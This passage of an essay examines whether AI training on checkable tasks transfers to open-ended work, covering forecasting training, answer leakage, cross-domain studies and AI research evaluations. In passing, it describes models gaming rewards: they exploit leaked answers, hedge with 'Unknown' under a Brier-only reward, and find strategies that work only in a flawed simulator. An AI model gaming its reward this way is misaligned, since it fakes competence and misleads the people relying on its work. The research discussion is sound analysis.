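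In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) goes further and argues that for most kinds of work the necessary data don't exist. He says the available text is mostly description and advice, and compares training on it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and it seems too strong for law, where public records contain the written arguments and the judgments. But these records don't show what would have happened if a lawyer had argued differently.

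Some scientific hypotheses are easier to test than others. A laboratory can prepare 1,000 identical samples and change one ingredient in some of them, which removes most of the confounding. Many questions in chemistry and materials science are therefore grindable, but slowly and expensively. The investment firm Wing describes companies that use laboratory results as the training reward, including Periodic Labs, which runs robotic laboratories to look for new materials. Wing's article gives no results from this training. A hypothesis about whole populations, like Wei's example of the bison-and-broccoli diet, takes years to test, with few chances to start again.

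### Forecasting as an intermediate case

Forecasts of world events also have objective outcomes that arrive late. Their advantage as a training task is that a forecast rarely changes the event, so a model can make 16 forecasts of the same election and one result is enough to score them all.

A common score is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If the true probability is q, the average score is:

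q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p = q, so a model gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. An exaggerated forecast can still score better on a single outcome. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 90% beats a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens. But the 90% forecast has a worse average score, 0.25 compared with 0.21.

The forecasting company Mantic gives a similar example in a guest post for the AI lab Thinking Machines, *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026). In its simulation, an overconfident forecast scored higher 60% of the time but did worse on average. To reduce the noise, Mantic bases part of the reward on a reference forecast from several frontier models, but this also rewards agreement with those models. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* argues that the noise averages out if the developer gradually lowers the learning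 rate. That may be right, but averaging out the noise requires many questions.

Han and colleagues train models on events that haven't happened yet. Each evening their system selects about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature. The model searches the web and gives a probability. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate over successive rounds. The answers can't leak because nobody knows them yet, but the method is slow. At one update a day, 10,400 updates would take 28 years, and questions about next year would take a year to score.

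### How answers leak

Most developers instead train on questions that have already resolved and hide everything published after the forecast date. The answer may still be in the model's pre-training data.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions. The models did much better on questions that resolved before their knowledge cutoff, the date when their training text ends, than on later ones. When they were told to use only information from before 2023, 52% of that gap remained. The remaining gap was larger for models trained to reason, even though their written reasoning almost never mentioned later events.

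The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered the period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), and GPT-5.1, whose training text ended earlier, had 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Some of DeepSeek's advantage may come from more recent background knowledge, which *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes from knowledge of the outcome.

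Answers can leak in other ways. *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes questions that were already open at the model's cutoff, because the training text may contain relevant news. Search engines can return later information despite a date limit. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows with the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If a dataset contains only questions that resolved by January 2024, the answer must be yes, because "no" would take until 2036 to confirm. At least 3.8% of one dataset had this problem.

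If a training question leaks its answer, the model is rewarded for finding the answer instead of forecasting it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had a language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles. Over 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained their own answer. Training on questions without removing the leaks made a model worse at forecasting. After all the filtering, 52,183 questions remained.

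### Results from training on outcomes

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (*Future-as-Label*, 2026) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 resolved events. On 293 later questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a Qwen model seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training. The starting score was barely better than always answering 50%, so some of the gain may come from learning how often such events happen and being less overconfident. Turtel's team says that all the training events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, but Chandak's team notes that Qwen3 models have no official cutoff date.

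Chandak and colleagues used questions answered with a name or place instead of yes or no, because a model with faulty reasoning can still get half of yes-or-no questions right. When they used a version of the Brier score as the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. On events from May to August 2025, their 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

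Mantic's first guest post, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This put it about level with the best general models of the time. The model had background research for each question, and without the research the gain was about 3 points instead of 7.

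For the later run, Mantic trained a smaller model to do the research as well. Mantic removed duplicates, off-topic questions and poor ones from the roughly 848,000 numerical questions that resolved on three platforms in 2026. Only about 3,900 remained, so it generated 45,000 more from the news. The model's tools also had to return only information available on the forecast date. The run would have taken about nine years under the usage limits of outside data services, so Mantic built its own databases, including every past version of Wikipedia. The trained model was roughly as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 on its medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost.

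### AI forecasters against people

In summer 2026, Mantic's system and one other AI system finished ahead of more than 600 people in the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting contest. They were the first AI systems to do so. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate Metaculus comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

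These results show that AI systems can now forecast about as well as very good people, but they are weaker evidence that training on outcomes works. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that the best recipe in tournaments so far had been to give a general model good research, without training it in forecasting. On another test, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably matched the best human forecasters, but *The copier line* finds that none of the 527 forecasters there demonstrably beat the market prices they were shown.

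Forecasting an event also differs from deciding what to do about it. A company choosing whether to enter the German market needs to know what will happen if it does and what will happen if it doesn't. Only one of these will happen, so nobody can ever score the other forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

### Three replies

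Some researchers hope that skills learned on tasks that are quick to check will carry over to slow ones, so that models need little practice on the slow ones. Others think this practice is necessary and try to help models learn more from each attempt.

The first is to learn from fewer attempts. Models already learn a lot from the text in their context during a session, but changing their parameters takes far more data. Patel's example is Cursor's code-completion model, which learns from use, but by making the same kind of prediction more than 400 million times a day. He suggests on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to make the predictions it would have made with a long session's experience in its context. This provides a signal at every token and needs no final reward, although the model may also absorb any mistaken conclusions it drew during the session.

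To support this reply, researchers would have to show that a model trained on a few dozen real projects does better on the next ones than a copy without that training, and that it keeps its other skills. Reed objects that efficient learning doesn't help where there are no data. More efficient learning also can't extract information that the results don't contain. The company with 20 decisions a year would still need 21 years of results, unless the model already had a good idea of which decisions were likely to matter.

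A model could also practise in a learned simulation, which Patel calls dreaming. EfficientZero, a game-playing model, plays dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one, and Patel thinks it would probably beat a human novice after both had played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours. A market is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and Reed doubts that it can be done even in principle, because people's preferences become known only when they make choices. A simulator is also a learned verifier, so a model may find strategies that work only because the simulator is wrong.

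*Proof-Carrying Cognition* proposes keeping the simulator accurate by training it only to predict real outcomes, and relying on it less when its predictions drift from those outcomes. In the paper's small programming experiments, testing the attempts that the verifier rated highest was about ten times as efficient as testing attempts at random. However, an alarm meant to detect drift failed its first test. Supporters of simulation would have to show that strategies that do best in the simulator also do best in reality, and that this remains true after long training against the simulator.

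Finally, models could learn while people use them. Patel imagines a model that works with someone for a week, then trains on the experience if it gets a thumbs up. He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's compute already goes to serving users, but models now learn almost nothing from that work. Reed also expects the missing data to come from real use, though slowly and at great expense.

A user's thumbs up after a week is a preference label like those used to train reward models. It shows that the user liked the work, but not whether a business plan succeeded a year later. A convincing test would randomly assign customers to either a model that keeps learning or a frozen copy, then compare later outcomes such as sales or the number of bugs that came back. A developer with millions of users could collect many such outcomes at once, but would still have to wait a year to measure one-year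 outcomes.

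## Whether training on checkable tasks improves the rest

Slow or disputed feedback would matter much less if models could learn the skills they need from other tasks. A student who practises algebra may get better at physics without doing any physics. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code might similarly improve a model's essays, business plans and research.

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on checkable tasks and leaves another copy unchanged. Both copies then write strategy memos, and readers compare the memos without knowing which copy wrote which. If the readers prefer the trained copy's memos, skill from the training has transferred to memo writing. Forecasts of AI progress depend on a stronger claim, that enough skill transfers for work that is hard to check to improve as fast as work that is easy to check.

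New models write better memos than old ones, but that alone isn't evidence of transfer from checkable tasks, because developers also train models against rubrics and human preferences and keep changing the pre-training data.

### Predictions about transfer

The most optimistic view is that varied practice produces general ability. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning could repeat the success of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which learned from a huge variety of text and could pick up new tasks from a few examples. They expect models trained across thousands of varied environments to adapt to unfamiliar problems in the same way. For example, a model that has recovered from dead ends in thousands of different programs may have learned something that helps it recover from them in other tasks.

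In June 2026, Toby Ord disputed an account from Anthropic in which progress is uniform across tasks, arguing that tasks outside the checkable set improve less and may level off lower. The possibility of a lower ceiling matters more than the slower improvement. Open-ended work that improves at half the speed still reaches the same standard in twice the time, but if it levels off lower, no amount of extra practice on checkable tasks will close the gap, and the developer needs feedback on the open-ended work itself.

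Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks." They are discussing whether AI can automate AI research, and point out that most tests of this use tasks where success is easy to verify. They still expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly.

A gap today doesn't refute the optimistic view, because its supporters can say that training hasn't been varied enough yet. But they would have to show that the gap shrinks as training becomes more varied.

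Many experts agree that AI performs worse on tasks that are hard to verify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts, reviewed the literature and held a workshop on what prevents AI from automating most cognitive work. Its report, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, lists this weakness as one of eight limitations. Most of the experts interviewed thought that scaling up language models would be enough to reach human-level AI, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Still, this is only evidence about expert opinion. The report also lists long tasks, messy environments and original insight as separate limitations.

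### Training on one subject and testing on another

The most direct evidence comes from training a model on one subject and testing it on others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, planning, coding and instruction-following. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had gained little elsewhere.

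To find out why, the team trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other subjects, while copies fine-tuned on worked solutions often lost general abilities. So transfer depends on the training method as well as the subject.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 92,000 automatically checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained on other subjects. They had to be trained directly on logic, simulation or tables to improve much at them. The team attributes this difference to pre-training text containing much more mathematics, code and science than the other three subjects.

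These results suggest some transfer but don't settle the question. The tests mostly used tasks that a program can score, because that is the practical way to test many models on many subjects. Learning mathematics may help a model solve science problems with definite answers without helping it decide which scientific problems are worth solving.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that training on checkable tasks improves writing only to a limited extent. R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read, and R1 needed separate examples of writing. Forecasting is more encouraging, because general models with good research tools did well at it without special training.

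### AI research as a test case

AI research includes work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and work that isn't, such as choosing a research question. Several groups have tested models on both kinds.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran "shadow evaluations" based on the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

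The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the human researchers' but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

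Only some of these failures fit the idea that models lack judgement where it is hard to check. The agents also broke strict limits on the length of the paper, which a program could have checked instantly. And they received dozens of AI-written reviews that raised many of the same problems as the human graders, but mostly added caveats instead of fixing the problems.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already chosen their own approach to the question and also knew that an AI had written the work. But ordinary blind review has flaws too, since two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Both models are now several months old.

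Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can discover a machine-learning technique that improves results as much as one from a recent human paper the model has never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report the first comparison, against a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

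The comparison is demanding because Epoch AI picked a technique that had already succeeded. Many human teams given the same problem and budget would presumably have found nothing as good. A low score shows that the agents can't yet match a successful invention, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives almost the opposite impression. It measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results once somebody else has chosen the problem. The model plans each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries it out, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks, and 24 human experts provided the baseline, with the best attempt at each task counting.

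Sherburn measures a model's "experimental taste" by the computing power its experiments need, so a model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing power has twice the taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human attempt. So at least one kind of research judgement has reached an expert level. But the tasks still end in a score, and the model doesn't have to decide which problem is worth studying.

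*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, includes tasks that depend on people's judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best evaluation designs, including those from Opus 5.5, had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

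That trend matters for the claim that the chasm is *growing*. The rejected papers that Kapoor and colleagues cite show a gap at one point in time, and they come from a project that all three of them worked on. Showing that the gap is growing requires repeated measurements of both kinds of task. METR's results suggest that open-ended work is improving too, but they don't show how fast it is improving compared with coding.

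### Does checkability explain the differences?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks at the company without human help. These figures seem well suited to judging whether training on checkable tasks improves the rest, because they cover many kinds of task at one company. Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

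If checkability explained the difference, the results would probably be reversed. A developer can test serving code by comparing its outputs with those of the existing version and measuring its speed. It can be much harder to tell whether an odd pattern in a training run is a real problem, and finding out may take days.

Other explanations fit better. Serving code has to work with a large existing system, and one mistake can break it. Monitoring may mostly consist of noticing familiar warning signs. It may also be easy when nothing goes wrong. If four-fifths of runs are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problem" will be right four-fifths of the time.

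The length of a task matters as well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of completion without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents were less successful at longer tasks in both months. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the rise may not reflect ability alone. Comparisons between types of task have the same problem, because a researcher may delegate only the easy monitoring jobs but try the agent on difficult serving code.

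The next table lists these results with the others. For OpenAI's two tasks, the middle column describes how such work could be checked, not how OpenAI estimated success.

| Task | What can settle the result | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments (TasteVal) | A numerical score | Best model above the expert baseline |
| Inventing a training method (InnovationEval) | A measured gain, after costly experiments | 15% of the human method's gain |
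| Writing serving code (OpenAI) | Mostly tests and timings | 25% done without help |
| Monitoring training runs (OpenAI) | Later events in the run | 79% done without help |
| Answering a research question (shadow evaluations) | The original authors' judgement | Both papers rejected |
| Designing an AI evaluation (METR) | METR staff's judgement | None considered useful |

Models did badly at both tasks that depended on expert judgement, as the law would suggest. But their results on tasks with a measurable outcome ranged from very weak to better than experts, so a measurable outcome didn't guarantee good performance in this small and uneven sample. One reason is that measuring the outcome can still take a lot of resources, as it does in InnovationEval.

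### Verifier's law as a prediction

Wei published verifier's law in July 2025, so later results can test it. The law predicts fast progress on tasks that are objective and quick to check, and the formal proofs of 2026 support this prediction.

Wei's stronger claim, that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, is harder to test. If a task stays unsolved, a supporter can say that it needs more time or isn't solvable.

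The proportional version of the law could fail if models didn't improve at a task that was easy to check and that they had practised heavily. Computer use seemed to be an example until developers built copies of websites for models to practise on, and scores rose. This supports a revised law that includes the resources needed for each attempt as well as for each check.

AI might improve as fast at a task that is hard to check as at one that is easy to check. Forecasting comes close to being an example, since the best bots caught up with professional forecasters in about a year. Wei could fairly reply that his law concerns how easy it is to train AI on a task, while much of this progress came from models with no special training in forecasting. But progress elsewhere can still improve AI at a task that is hard to train on directly, so the law can't by itself predict which abilities models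 will lack.

### The tasks that benchmarks leave out

Most of the evidence about AI progress comes from benchmarks, and developers prefer benchmarks that are easy to grade. Kirgis and colleagues note that automatic grading makes tests objective, repeatable and cheap, but limits them to tasks where success can be measured with a metric chosen in advance.

Suppose half of all office work is easy to grade. Over a year, models gain 30 points on that half and 10 on the other, for a true average of 20. If 90% of benchmarks cover the easily graded half, the average benchmark gain is 28, and a reader will overestimate progress on office work as a whole. If models had instead gained 30 points on both halves, the average benchmark gain would be 30, only 2 points higher. Readers can therefore learn very little from published averages about whether skills transfer.

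The choice of tests can also exaggerate the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. Researchers who build a new open-ended test usually want one that current models fail, because a test that every model passes is of little use. Comparing results on such a test with results on old coding benchmarks would make models look worse at open-ended work even if they had improved equally at both.

Quick human judgements of open-ended work can also be unreliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. After experts carried out the projects, reviewers rated the ones based on human ideas higher. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but ideas are still hard to judge before anyone has tried them.

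Rates of progress are hard to compare even with good grading. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores are only ordinal: they can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. A rise from 80% to 90% on a coding test and a rise from 5 to 6 on an essay scale have no common unit. Claims that a gap is growing, or that performance on one task is improving twice as fast as on another, require such a unit.

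TasteVal shows that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the unit. The best models' experimental taste, measured by the computing power it saves, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the same models are measured by their final scores on the same tasks, performance doubles every 14.6 months and hasn't accelerated.

### Other explanations for the gap

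Coding differs from fields like business strategy in more ways than being easier to check. The public internet contains a huge amount of code, often with its full history, while companies rarely publish the arguments behind their decisions. In Cheng's experiments, all six subjects had automatic checks, so checkability can't explain why performance improved in only some of them without direct practice. The amount of pre-training text can explain the difference, although the team didn't vary the text to test this.

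AI companies also focus more on coding. Their employees write code and can judge the results, and their customers buy coding tools. A company that spent as much on legal work might make fast progress there too. The effect of this investment is hard to separate from the effect of checkability, since companies invest in coding partly because its verifiers make the training work.

Open-ended tasks also tend to be long. A research project takes months, while a competition problem takes about an hour. The studies in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found that agents beat human experts at AI research tasks when both had little time, and lost when both had a lot. If models mainly struggle with length, they should also fail at long projects with excellent tests. The MirrorCode results are consistent with this, since every model failed the most complex programs.

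There is also direct evidence that feedback on the task itself matters. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) collected about 25,000 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. The scientists rated the novelty, probability of being true and other qualities of research ideas that language models had developed from the scientists' own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

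The leading models had presumably practised mathematics and code far more, but that practice didn't teach them to judge ideas as these scientists do. A modest amount of relevant feedback helped a much smaller model more. The result fits Ord's view better than the optimistic one, but agreeing with scientists isn't the same as being right, and Evans found that they favoured ideas similar to their own.

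The same study has some evidence for transfer. Models trained to reason produced a wider range of hypotheses than other models, which kept suggesting similar ideas. Much of the training that teaches models to reason uses checkable problems. But reasoning models tend to be newer and to use more computation on each answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

### What a fair test would look like

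A fair test would give four copies of one model the same amount of extra training compute. The first would train on a few kinds of checkable task, the second on thousands of kinds, the third on more text, and the fourth on expert feedback on open-ended work. If the optimistic view is right, the second copy should clearly beat the first on open-ended tasks and come close to the fourth. If Ord is right, the gain should be smaller and flatten out as training continues.

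The tasks should differ in checkability but be alike in other ways. For example, models could do software tasks that take a person either one hour or eight. At each length, half the tasks would be features graded by hidden tests, and the other half would be design decisions judged by experienced engineers who don't know who made them. Since all the tasks would involve the same programs, pre-training data and commercial interest would be roughly equal for both halves. If models did equally well on both halves at one hour and equally badly at eight, length would explain the results better than checkability.

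Results should be reported in a unit that applies to both kinds of task, such as the time a skilled person needs to produce work of equal quality. They should also be reported separately for each type of task. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of profile because a model can match experts on one task and fail another that most people find simple. To find out whether a gap is growing, the same group would need to repeat the test with new models and comparable graders.

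The test would also need clear rules about human help. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, criticise a demonstration in which Google's agents built an operating system for $917, supposedly from a single prompt. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the prompt nor the code.

Such a test would be expensive. Researchers would need about 90 projects per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a model whose papers succeed 50% of the time and one whose papers succeed 30% of the time. Kirgis's team allowed $3,000 of model use per project, so at that rate the 180 projects would cost up to $540,000, not counting experiments or graders. The graders would be harder to arrange than the money, because each paper needs an expert who knows the question well and can spend days reviewing it.
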